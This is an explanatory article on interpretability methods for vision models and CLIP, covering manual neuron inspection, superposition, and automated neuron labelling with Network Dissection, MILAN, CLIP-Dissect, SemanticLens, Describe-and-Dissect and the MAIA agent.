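# Automated neuron description and dictionary learning for vision transformers and CLIP

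## What there is to read in a vision model, and why reading it by hand did not scale

A neural network for images turns a grid of pixels into an output, such as the name of an object, through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in those layers, but nobody specifies what each part does, so interpretability researchers try to work it out. Through the 2010s, they mostly studied vision models by looking at neurons, the native units of a network, one at a time. Two later lines of work automate much of this process. Automated neuron description labels each neuron with a word, phrase or sentence about what it responds to. Dictionary learning uses a small auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, to learn a larger set of directions from the model's internal activity, and labels those directions instead of the neurons.

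### Where the neurons are

A convolutional network slides small filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Since the filter does the same computation at every position, researchers usually treat the whole channel as one neuron. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given image or image patch. Much of the early work used GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier from Google. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a Google Research blog post, describes how GoogLeNet's layers build up a picture from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

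A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into squares and turns each square into a vector called a patch token. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel squares gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens. Most designs add one more vector, the CLS token, which starts out the same for every image and gathers information about the whole image as it passes through the layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens. A feedforward network then processes each token separately by expanding its vector into a wider hidden layer, applying a nonlinear function and projecting the result back down. Attention and the feedforward network both add their output to the residual stream, a running vector that each token carries through the network.

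A neuron in a ViT is one hidden unit of a feedforward layer. ViT-Base, a common mid-sized design, has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in all, and each produces a separate activation for every token.

Individual neurons are more promising to read than individual coordinates of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why using word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and fold the inverse into the weights applied to it, all the coordinates change but the model behaves identically, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something. The same is roughly true of the residual stream. Neurons differ because a nonlinear function is applied to each one separately, which breaks this symmetry. That gives features some reason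 to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

### CLIP and DINO

GoogLeNet learned from photographs that people had sorted into a fixed list of categories. Two later families of model, CLIP and DINO, learn without such a list. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Fortune (2021) put its training data at 400 million images from the internet. Training takes a batch of *N* images with their captions and turns each into a vector of length one, $u_i$ for image *i* and $v_i$ for its caption. It then adjusts both encoders so that each image's vector lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch:

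$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a learned scale. A symmetric term does the same for each caption against all the images. After training, any text can be used as a classifier by encoding it and finding the images with nearby embeddings. The image encoder comes in convolutional and ViT versions.

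DINO, a family of ViTs from Meta, is trained without captions. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image. Training adjusts the student's weights to make its output match the teacher's, while the teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's. Adjustments to the teacher's output keep the networks from giving every image the same output. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also train the student to match the teacher's output for individual patches that are hidden from the student. Because DINO has no text encoder, words for its neurons have to come from another model or from people.

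### Inspecting a neuron by hand

The simplest manual method needs only a large collection of images, called a probing set. A researcher runs the images through the model, records one neuron's activation on each, and looks at those with the highest values, called the top-activating images. If they all show dog snouts, the neuron probably detects snouts, but it might instead detect fur or something else that tends to appear with snouts.

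Feature visualization addresses that ambiguity by generating an image that strongly activates the neuron. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, the article behind Google's post, describes the method. It starts from random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the neuron's activation, changes the pixels a little in that direction, and repeats. Because every change is chosen to raise the activation, the method separates what causes the neuron to respond from what merely appears alongside the cause. Without constraints, it produces high-frequency static that the network responds to strongly but people can't interpret. Researchers therefore penalise fine-grained noise, jitter and rotate the image between steps so that only robust patterns survive, or restrict the search to images that a separate generative model can produce. Stronger constraints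 give more natural pictures but make it less clear whether a detail came from the neuron or from the constraint.

One neuron in the article shows how a person combines synthetic images with top-activating ones. The first synthetic image suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dog heads, including the eyes. The researchers then generated several images with a penalty for resembling each other. Some had no eyes, but they shared fur texture. The top-activating images also fit fur texture, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture happened to resemble dog fur.

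In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a large experiment with human participants and found that natural top-activating images helped people more than synthetic ones in every model for which they could compare the two. They left synthetic images out for ViTs because there is no generally accepted way to make them.

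Making a convincing case about even one group of neurons takes more than pictures. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Images synthesized to activate the neurons showed curves, as did the photographs that activated them most. Artificial drawings of curves activated the neurons only at the expected angles. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron stopped responding as the next in the family started. The other three arguments used the network's weights: the incoming weights implemented a procedure for detecting curves, later neurons for circles and spirals used the output, and weights set by hand closely imitated the originals. The researchers still could not rule out that some rare second stimulus also activated the neurons. They said their general claim that neurons are usually understandable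 was based on "thousands of hours of studying individual neurons".

### What careful reading found in CLIP

The best-known manual study of CLIP came a year later. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, mainly the mid-sized RN50-x4. It found neurons that respond to the same idea across very different kinds of picture. A Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of the costume, comic drawings, spiders, and an image of the written word "spider". Other neurons respond to emotions, regions of the world, art styles, holidays or brands. The researchers judged 76% of a random sample of 50 neurons interpretable, 18% responsive to several unrelated things but with readable parts, and 6% unreadable so far. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure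 runs from 64% to 88%.

Top-activating images show only the extreme end of a neuron's range, so for a few neurons the authors collected images at every level of activation and had a person sort them into categories without seeing the activations. For a Donald Trump neuron, this took about 650 images. At the highest activations, more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% of the images were related to Trump. Associates such as Mike Pence appeared at lower activations. For an East Africa neuron, with more than 400 sorted images, the strongest activations came from flags and country names, but the medium activations, which are far more common, seemed to relate mostly to people's ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top images would have labelled the neuron "East Africa" and missed what it responds to most of the time.

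This work was careful but covered very little of CLIP. The study reports that 64 neurons are 2.5% of the layer in RN50-x4, so the layer has about 2,560 neurons. Examining just three of them in full meant sorting more than 1,500 images by hand. At the same rate, the rest of the layer would require well over a million images, and CLIP has many layers and comes in several sizes. Goh and colleagues also had trouble making feature visualization work on the largest CLIP models, and did not know why.

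### Neurons that mean several things

Reading neurons by hand was also difficult because some respond to more than one thing. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues conclude that it responds to unrelated things rather than to a shared shape, such as headlights that resemble eyes, because the synthetic images contain whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons are hard to label, and they also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

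"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" traces how a neuron can come to respond to unrelated things. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels below and windows above. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, later layers can still distinguish them, and the network needs one fewer neuron. This is an example of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space.

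Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks do this when training rewards it. They forced a list of features $x$ through a narrower layer and asked for the list back:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and a middle layer of two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features when features were usually present, but represented more of them when features were rare.

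A network can gain by fitting five features into two dimensions if those features are rarely active together. Suppose the five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, it reads as 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along its two neighbours and −0.81 along the other two. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, the output shows feature 2, which is absent, and loses the two that are present. It is less certain whether this holds for large vision models, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

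CLIP gives some reason to look beyond single neurons. The model can often recognise a photograph of San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, yet OpenAI reports that its researchers found no San Francisco neuron in their study of the model. It suspects that a direction or some more complicated structure represents the city. Still, neurons seem to be more readable than random directions in activation space. An early study found the two about equally meaningful, but *Feature Visualization* and Goh and colleagues both found neurons readable more often. These comparisons leave open whether a well-chosen direction would be more readable than a neuron.

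### Two meanings of keeping pace

People who ask whether interpretability has kept pace with vision models may be asking about coverage, which is the share of a model's units that have an explanation. Or they may be asking about understanding, which is whether an explanation lets someone predict or change what the model does.

Google had images for every channel of GoogLeNet in 2017, and OpenAI published synthetic and top-activating images for every neuron in RN50-x4 in 2021. Computers could produce these images at scale, but a person still had to look at them and work out what they meant.

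The CLIP researchers also tested their explanations of neurons by using them to change the model's output and measuring how often this worked. They noticed that a neuron for piggy banks also responds to dollar signs, and predicted that pasting dollar signs onto an unrelated photograph would make the model see a piggy bank. This worked 36.4% of the time across 1,000 test images. Writing "trash" to make the model see a waste container, an idea that came from another neuron, worked 95.4% of the time. Studying neurons was not the only way to find such attacks, since blind search through class names also found some that worked. *Zoom In* proposes a stricter standard, that someone who understands a circuit (a group of connected features) should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

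Every neuron in a model could have a label that fails that test, or only three neurons could have labels, all of which pass. Much of the disagreement about automation is over whether failing labels or missing labels are the bigger problem.

One view is that automatic labels have restored the pace that researchers lost as models grew. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) is typical of this view. It argues that visualization leaves much of the interpretation to people and cannot serve large-scale analysis, so a program should write the descriptions. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) extends the idea to an agent that designs and runs its own experiments on a neuron. The teams that train sparse autoencoders on CLIP and DINO tend to think instead that the neuron was the wrong unit and that learned dictionaries are the remedy, based on superposition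 as Elhage and colleagues describe it. More sceptical researchers think automation has produced labels faster than it has improved understanding. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel are the closest to this view here, since they found the neurons of newer and larger models no easier for people to interpret than GoogLeNet's. Even they want automated measures of interpretability, which they hope developers could use to optimise models directly for interpretability.

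## The case for labelling every neuron: captioning and matching with CLIP

Someone who worries that a classifier relies on watermarks only needs to find the few neurons that respond to watermarks and study those carefully. The best argument for automatic labelling is that it gives every neuron a rough label, which people can use to decide where to look. The labels can be imperfect, as long as they are right often enough and easy enough to produce for a whole model. Between 2017 and 2025, researchers made labels much easier to produce, moved from a fixed list of concepts to open-ended text, and used the results to find real faults in image classifiers.

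### Network Dissection: matching neurons to labelled pixels

The earliest of these methods compared each neuron with a fixed list of concepts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) merged several existing image collections into a probing set called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

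For each neuron *k*, the method first finds a threshold that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole probing set. It then enlarges the neuron's coarse grid of activations to the size of the image and marks every pixel above the threshold. This gives a region $M_k(x)$ for each image *x*. If $L_c(x)$ is the region that shows concept *c*, the neuron's score for that concept is the intersection over union:

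$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. The neuron receives the label of its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since an overlap of just under 8% of each region is enough when the two cover equal areas. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many neurons receive labels but not how networks rank. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still uses the 0.04 cut-off.

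Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers to check neuron labels for a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, trained to recognise types of place. Among the neurons that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early neurons detect.

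An experiment with the same tool gave a reason to label individual neurons. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new direction mixed many neurons. A rotation loses no information, since the next layer can undo it. The rotated directions matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the neurons did, which suggests that readable concepts tend to align with individual neurons rather than lying equally in every direction.

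They also found more distinct concepts in deeper networks. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zimmermann and colleagues later found no comparable improvement when they tested people. The results may differ partly because Network Dissection counts concepts over a whole layer, so a wider layer has more chances to match one. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer produced many more matches, with slightly lower accuracy.

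The fixed list was the method's main weakness. A neuron that responds to something missing from Broden scores badly however clear its behaviour is, and adding a concept means finding or making images with that concept marked pixel by pixel. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even in ResNet only a small fraction of neurons scored above 0.04 for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any neuron. The unlabelled neurons are hard to interpret, since a low score can mean either that a neuron is unreadable or that the list lacks the right word. The program can also choose a related word instead of the right one. For example, it labelled one AlexNet neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

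### MILAN: captioning a neuron

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* replaced the list with free text. Its method, MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), represents a neuron by its 15 top-activating images. A mask on each image highlights the regions where the neuron's activation is above its 99th percentile. MILAN then aims to describe what the highlighted regions have in common.

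Ordinary captioning models can't do this well because they learn to describe one whole image at a time. The researchers therefore collected their own training data. They took about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, including image classifiers, image generators and a DINO vision transformer, and asked three crowd workers per neuron to describe its highlighted regions in a sentence. The 60,000 descriptions cost about $4,800, or eight cents each.

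MILAN trains two models on this data. The first is a captioner. An existing image classifier turns the highlighted part of each of the 15 images into a vector, and a text decoder draws on all 15 vectors to write a description word by word. This gives $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person who saw the set of regions *E* would write description *d*. The second model sees only the text of the descriptions and estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write *d* about any neuron at all. MILAN looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

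$$\mathrm{pmi}(d;E) = \log p(d\mid E) - \log p(d)$$

The second term penalises generic captions. "Objects" plausibly describes almost any set of images, so the captioner gives it a high probability, but $p(d)$ is also high and the two largely cancel. The term penalises a specific phrase that people rarely write much less.

In practice the full penalty is too strong. It discourages common words such as "the", which makes the descriptions clumsy, so the researchers multiply $\log p(d)$ by a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2. Suppose a neuron responds to grass near animals, as one neuron in the study does, and the two models give these made-up probabilities:

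| Description | $p(d\mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | PMI | Weighted PMI ($\lambda=0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.69 | −1.70 |
| grass near animals | 0.06 | 0.001 | 4.09 | −1.43 |
| grazing zebras | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 5.30 | −3.91 |

The captioner alone would choose "animals", while full PMI would choose "grazing zebras", which barely fits but is very rare. The weighted version chooses "grass near animals". MILAN applies this score to 50 candidates to which the captioner already assigns high probability.

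The researchers held one network out of MILAN's training and compared MILAN's labels for that network with human descriptions. BERTScore measured how similar the two texts were, using a language model's embeddings. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four classifiers, while Network Dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25. The captioner without the penalty scored between 0.27 and 0.34, so the penalty helped on every network, though on one by only 0.01. These scores look low partly because people describe the same neuron in different words, and human descriptions scored only 0.17 to 0.27 against each other. When trained on convolutional networks alone, MILAN still scored 0.34 on DINO's neurons, which is early evidence that the approach also works on transformers.

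The researchers treat these scores as a sanity check and say the real test is whether the labels are useful. Their most convincing example is an experiment with text in images. They trained a small ResNet on ten classes of photograph and printed the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. At test time, every image carried a random class name, which was usually wrong. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without the misleading text.

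MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons the researchers examined. They ranked these 300 by importance on ordinary validation images and deleted the least important first. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. When the researchers ignored the labels and ranked all neurons in the same way, the gain was less than one point, so the labels carried useful information. However, they used the misleading images themselves to find the best number of deletions. When they chose the number without those images, the gain was 3.1 points. Even the 4.9-point gain recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

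They also used MILAN to audit classifiers trained on a version of ImageNet in which faces were blurred to protect people's privacy. ImageNet is a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers searched the labels for words such as "face" and "nose", so they only had to check the matching neurons by hand. The models trained on blurred images still had 142 neurons selective for human faces, compared with 213 in the models trained on ordinary images. A few of those 142 seemed to respond more strongly to female faces or Asian faces.

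MILAN's mistakes are often plausible. It gave the label "noodle dishes" to a neuron that responds to yellow and green animals, food and instruments. It described a DINO neuron for crowds as "athletes" because it captioned the scene around the highlighted region. It can also be vague despite the penalty. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) reports that MILAN used the label "text" more than 175 times on the last layer of a CLIP ResNet-50, while the paper's own method used it about 50 times. Many of those labels may be true, since CLIP does respond strongly to writing, but they don't distinguish the neurons from one another.

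### CLIP-Dissect: matching neurons to words

MILAN needs new human descriptions for kinds of images unlike its training data. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by using CLIP to match images with words. The method needs no training or labelled images. Its inputs are the model under study, any probing set of *N* images, and any list of *M* words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words.

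The method first uses CLIP to encode every image and every word, then stores the inner product of each image-word pair in a table *P* with one row per image and one column per word. Next, it runs the same images through the model under study and records one number per image for each neuron $k$, normally the neuron's average activation over all positions. These numbers form the neuron's activation vector $q_k$. Finally, it finds the word whose column in *P* best matches $q_k$.

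Suppose a neuron detects stripes. The probing set has three images and the list has three words, with made-up values:

| Image | "stripes" | "zebra" | "grass" | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on grass | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 5 |
| Striped shirt | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 4 |
| Ploughed field | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0 |

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is the obvious way to compare columns, but here it wrongly labels the neuron "zebra". It gives 0.94 for "zebra", 0.85 for "stripes" and 0.75 for "grass". The error comes from the ploughed field, whose furrows CLIP rates as slightly similar to "stripes". This lowers the score for "stripes" even though the neuron didn't respond to the image. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that cosine similarity works badly because it puts too much weight on images that don't activate the neuron.

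A better score applies MILAN's weighted PMI to only the top-activating images. Multiplying each row of the table by 10, exponentiating the values and dividing by their sum gives probabilities $p(t\mid x)$ for each word *t* given image *x*. "Stripes" has probability 0.28 for the zebra and 0.57 for the shirt, a product of 0.16. "Zebra" has 0.46 and 0.23, a product of 0.11, and the product for "grass" is about 0.05. To correct for words that fit everything, the method averages the same product over all neurons in the layer and subtracts $\lambda$ times the log of that average from the log of the product. If the averages are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.10, and $\lambda$ is 1, the scores are 1.2 for "stripes", 1.0 for "zebra" and −0.7 for "grass", so the neuron now gets the right label, "stripes".

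One difficulty remains, which is that nobody knows how many of the top images really show what the neuron detects. The version that Oikarinen and Weng prefer, SoftWPMI, gives each image a probability $m_k(x)$ of belonging to the set:

$$\mathrm{score}(t,k) = \sum_{x}\log\bigl(1+m_k(x)\,(p(t\mid x)-1)\bigr) - \lambda\log p(t)$$

They set $m_k(x)$ to 0.998 for the top image, decrease it evenly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and use 0 for the rest, which therefore don't affect the score. An image with $m_k(x)=0.97$ can lower the score by at most 3.5, even if the word doesn't fit it at all, so one stray image can't rule out an otherwise good label.

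The neurons in a classifier's last layer offer a clean test because each one stands for a named class. Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP-Dissect to label the last layer of a ResNet-50, with the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the word list. SoftWPMI gave exactly the right label for 95.0% of the neurons, compared with 15.9% for cosine similarity. On a network that classifies places, CLIP-Dissect correctly labelled 58% of the neurons it could be tested on, compared with 44% for Network Dissection, although only Network Dissection had access to Broden's labels. The 95% figure is probably the best case, because training forces last-layer neurons to respond to one nameable thing but doesn't force the hidden neurons that people most want explained to do so.

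For hidden neurons, Oikarinen and Weng asked crowd workers to rate how well each label fitted the neuron's ten top-activating images, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study covered up to 200 neurons in each of five layers of two ResNets, with three ratings per neuron. The average rating was 3.57, between "neutral" and "agree". Labels picked at random averaged 2.61, which suggests that raters were generous. In a smaller study, two evaluators gave 1 for a good match, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a poor one, averaging 0.655. The first and last of the five layers scored higher than most of the middle ones.

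These ratings cover only the images that activate each neuron most strongly. For the neurons with the clearest labels, Oikarinen and Weng also sampled images with weaker activations. The labels fitted the top 0.1% of images quite well, but many images from the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to them. Goh and colleagues found the same problem with CLIP's East Africa neuron.

The strongest argument for CLIP-Dissect is its speed. On a single graphics processor, it labelled all of the roughly 3,900 neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in 3 minutes 50 seconds, or about 17 a second. MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection took more than four hours. Goh and colleagues had examined only three neurons in full by hand, although they learned far more about each one.

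CLIP-Dissect also works on vision transformers, since it needs only activations. Oikarinen and Weng ran it on a ViT-B/16 and found several neurons near the output that respond to settings such as kitchens and highways. But they showed only the most interpretable neurons, so these examples give little idea of how good the labels are across a transformer.

### SemanticLens: searching a whole model

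FALCON, a 2023 method by Kalibhat and colleagues, is meant to label neurons better by labelling fewer of them. According to *CoSy* (2024), which compares the accuracy of several labelling methods, FALCON crops a neuron's top-activating images to the relevant region, uses CLIP to find matching captions in a collection of 400 million, and extracts concepts from them. It then discards concepts that also fit the images that activate the neuron least, which removes words that merely describe the dataset. FALCON explains only the neurons it classes as explainable, which *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* reports are a small share of the total, so it is a poor fit for anyone who wants a label on every neuron.

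*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) is a more ambitious attempt to cover a whole model. SemanticLens maps each neuron to a point in CLIP's embedding space, where people can search for it as they would for a document. Fraunhofer HHI, the German research institute behind the work, lists the paper as published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025.

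The method crops each of a neuron's top-activating images to the part that drove the activation. CLIP, or a similar model *F*, encodes each crop, and the average of the resulting vectors represents the neuron:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x\in E_k}F(x)$$

The average stabilises after about 30 crops. To search for "watermark", a user encodes the word and looks for the neurons whose vectors are most similar to it, after subtracting their similarity to an empty prompt. The same comparison can label a neuron from a list of words, or leave it unlabelled if no word is more similar to its vector than the empty prompt is. A separate technique traces a prediction back through the network to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it. Dreyer and colleagues studied only neurons, but note that the method can also be applied to sparse autoencoder latents.

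In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a search for "person" turned up one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin, and the network used the dark-skin neuron when it classified steel drums. A more systematic audit starts from two lists for a class, one of features that ought to matter and one of features that shouldn't. For "ox", the first list included curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the second included palm trees, carts and Indian people, all of which often appear beside oxen in ImageNet. The audit then checks which list each neuron fits better and how much the neuron contributes to the class. Neurons for the unwanted features mattered for "ox".

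Dreyer and colleagues checked this by generating pictures of the unwanted features with no ox in them. Pictures with only one of these features rarely led the network to predict "ox", but when a picture combined an Indian person, a cart and palm trees, "ox" was among the top five predictions more than half the time. They repeated the audit, without this check, for 26 other ImageNet classes. In every class, some of the important neurons responded to background or irrelevant features, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". The evidence for these classes is weaker than for "ox" because it depends on CLIP's labels for the neurons and on estimates of their contributions. Still, finding that many suspicious neurons by hand would have taken a very long time.

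They then audited a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of skin. The labels revealed neurons for rulers, red skin and blue plasters. The network treated red skin and plasters as signs that a spot was not melanoma. To repair this, they tried deleting 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer and, separately, retraining the network on cleaned-up data with the same distractions added at random. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean images, for melanoma from 71.4% to 72.8%. But the network with deleted neurons still depended heavily on the distractions. A red tint cut its accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%, and only retraining greatly reduced the effect. The labels had correctly identified the problem, but removing the labelled neurons didn't fix it. Other neurons may have carried the same information without being clear enough to get the label.

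### Concepts that CLIP hasn't learned

CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens can only identify concepts that CLIP has learned. If a model detects something absent from CLIP's training data, these methods will return the nearest word CLIP has learned or nothing useful. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge this limitation and give astronomical images as a case where CLIP-Dissect may fail.

The limit is much looser than Broden's. Anyone can extend the word list by editing a text file, and longer lists help. On the last layer of ResNet-50, the average similarity between CLIP-Dissect's labels and the true class names rose from 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common words to 0.53 with 20,000. The probing set doesn't need to contain the concept either. Oikarinen and Weng used a set of small images with no birds or dogs, and CLIP-Dissect still named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for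 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified heron neurons partly from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection can't do this because a concept with no pixels in the probing set always scores zero.

Specialised fields can also use a version of CLIP trained on their own images. In the melanoma audit, Dreyer and colleagues used one trained on images of skin lesions, which could match terms such as "blue-white veil". This only works where someone has collected enough images with suitable text.

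When no word fits a neuron, SemanticLens can leave it unlabelled and flag it for a person to inspect, which gives some protection against mislabelling. This is how Dreyer and colleagues first noticed the Indian-person, palm-tree and watermark neurons in the ox example. CLIP can recognise all three, but none was on the original list of words.

A wrong label that looks right is harder to catch. Oikarinen and Weng found an early-layer neuron that CLIP-Dissect labelled "zebra" but probably detects stripes, and another labelled "underwater" that probably detects blue. The people who described the second neuron for MILAN's training data made the same mistake. CLIP has learned all four words, so a better vocabulary wouldn't help. The top-activating images fit both the right word and the wrong one, so a method that uses only those images has little basis for choosing between them.

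## Labels that language models propose and test

Several labelling methods use a language model to propose labels for a neuron and a text-to-image model to generate pictures of each label. The neuron's activations on those pictures help decide which label to keep. For example, pictures of a blue wall and a muddy brown lake bed would help show whether the neuron that CLIP-Dissect labels "underwater" detects underwater scenes or only the colour blue.

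### Describe-and-Dissect: five candidates and one test

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, built a simple version called Describe-and-Dissect (DnD). Its probing set combines photographs from ImageNet and Broden with crops of each neuron's top-activating images. To make the crops, DnD finds the threshold that best separates high from low values in the neuron's grid of activations, then cuts out the regions above it. The whole images stay in the set because cropping can remove useful context. For one early neuron, the crops led only to the label "blue", while the whole images led to "aquatic". Bai and colleagues count "aquatic" as an improvement, although a neuron that early in a network may well respond only to the colour.

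BLIP, a captioning model, then describes each of the top-activating images. GPT-3.5 Turbo strips the captions of unnecessary detail and writes five short candidate labels, each meant to cover what most of the captions have in common. Finally, the image generator Stable Diffusion makes ten pictures of each candidate. The model under study processes all 50, and the program ranks them by the neuron's activation. Candidate *j* receives the score

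$$\mathrm{score}_j = (N - r_j)\, s_j$$

Here *N* = 5 is the number of candidates. The program finds $r_j$ by taking the five best-ranked pictures for each candidate, averaging the squares of their ranks, and sorting the candidates by the result, so the best candidate has $r_j=1$. The other factor, $s_j$, is the average CLIP similarity between the candidate's pictures and the neuron's original top-activating images.

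As a made-up example, suppose two of the candidates are "blue objects" and "underwater scenes". The best blue pictures rank 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 out of 50, and the best underwater pictures rank 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The mean squared ranks are 20.6 and 56.4, so "blue objects" comes first and gets a factor of 4, while "underwater scenes" gets 3. If their similarities are 0.60 and 0.85, the final scores are 2.40 and 2.55, and "underwater scenes" wins even though the blue pictures activated the neuron more. The similarity factor favours candidates that look like the original images, which is the bias that generating new images was supposed to remove. The choice of formula seems to matter little, since volunteers gave similar ratings to labels chosen with and without this factor.

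Crowd workers preferred DnD's labels to those of earlier methods. Bai and colleagues showed them the ten images that most activated each of 800 neurons in a ResNet-50, with labels from four methods. On a scale from 1 to 5, DnD's labels averaged 4.15, CLIP-Dissect's 3.67, MILAN's 3.21 and Network Dissection's 3.14. Workers chose DnD's label as the best 51% of the time and CLIP-Dissect's 23% of the time. A smaller study of a ResNet-18 gave similar results.

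Most of this advantage seems to come from better captions. When Bai and colleagues removed the test with generated pictures and kept the first candidate, the average rating in a separate study fell only from 3.97 to 3.84. But the raters saw only top-activating images, so their ratings could not measure the benefit of catching labels that fit those images for the wrong reason.

Comparing labels with human descriptions was even less informative. Bai and colleagues used the descriptions that crowd workers wrote for MILAN, limited to 103 neurons on which at least two of the three descriptions roughly agreed. On average, the word "depictions", applied to every neuron, matched these descriptions better than the labels from DnD, MILAN or CLIP-Dissect.

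DnD also has trouble with neurons that respond to features that are hard to describe in a caption. It gave the label "patterned items" to a neuron with no clear meaning, and it missed line patterns that were part of natural scenes. In a network that classifies satellite photographs of land, it labelled 42% of the neurons in one layer "fishing". Deleting all of them changed the accuracy on each class by less than 0.01 percentage points. These neurons probably do almost nothing on satellite photographs, and the label may only describe ordinary photographs in the probing set, which included ImageNet and Broden.

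### MAIA: an agent that chooses its own experiments

DnD tests its five candidate labels only once, so it can't find the right label if it isn't among them. MAIA, the agent described in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, can revise its labels. It uses a language model that accepts images and writes code to run experiments with a set of tools.

*AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label units, including sparse autoencoder latents, and lists the tools in a compact version. One tool returns the real images that activate the neuron most, with their activation values. Others generate images from text, edit an existing image according to an instruction, and measure the neuron's activation on any image. The agent looks at the results, revises its hypothesis and runs another small experiment. When it is confident, it gives a description and a short label. After 25 rounds, the program prompts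 it to conclude.

The "underwater" neuron can illustrate how such a loop could work, using made-up activations. The agent first retrieves the top-activating images, which show reefs, divers and sharks. It then generates images of a blue wall and a brown lake bed, which give activations of 6 and 1. This suggests that the neuron responds to colour, but the two images differ in many other ways. The agent then takes a photograph of a diver that gave an activation of 7 and uses the editing tool to turn the water green. If the activation drops to 1 while the diver and fish remain, "blue" is the better label. This is a stronger test than DnD's because the edit changes little besides the water's colour.

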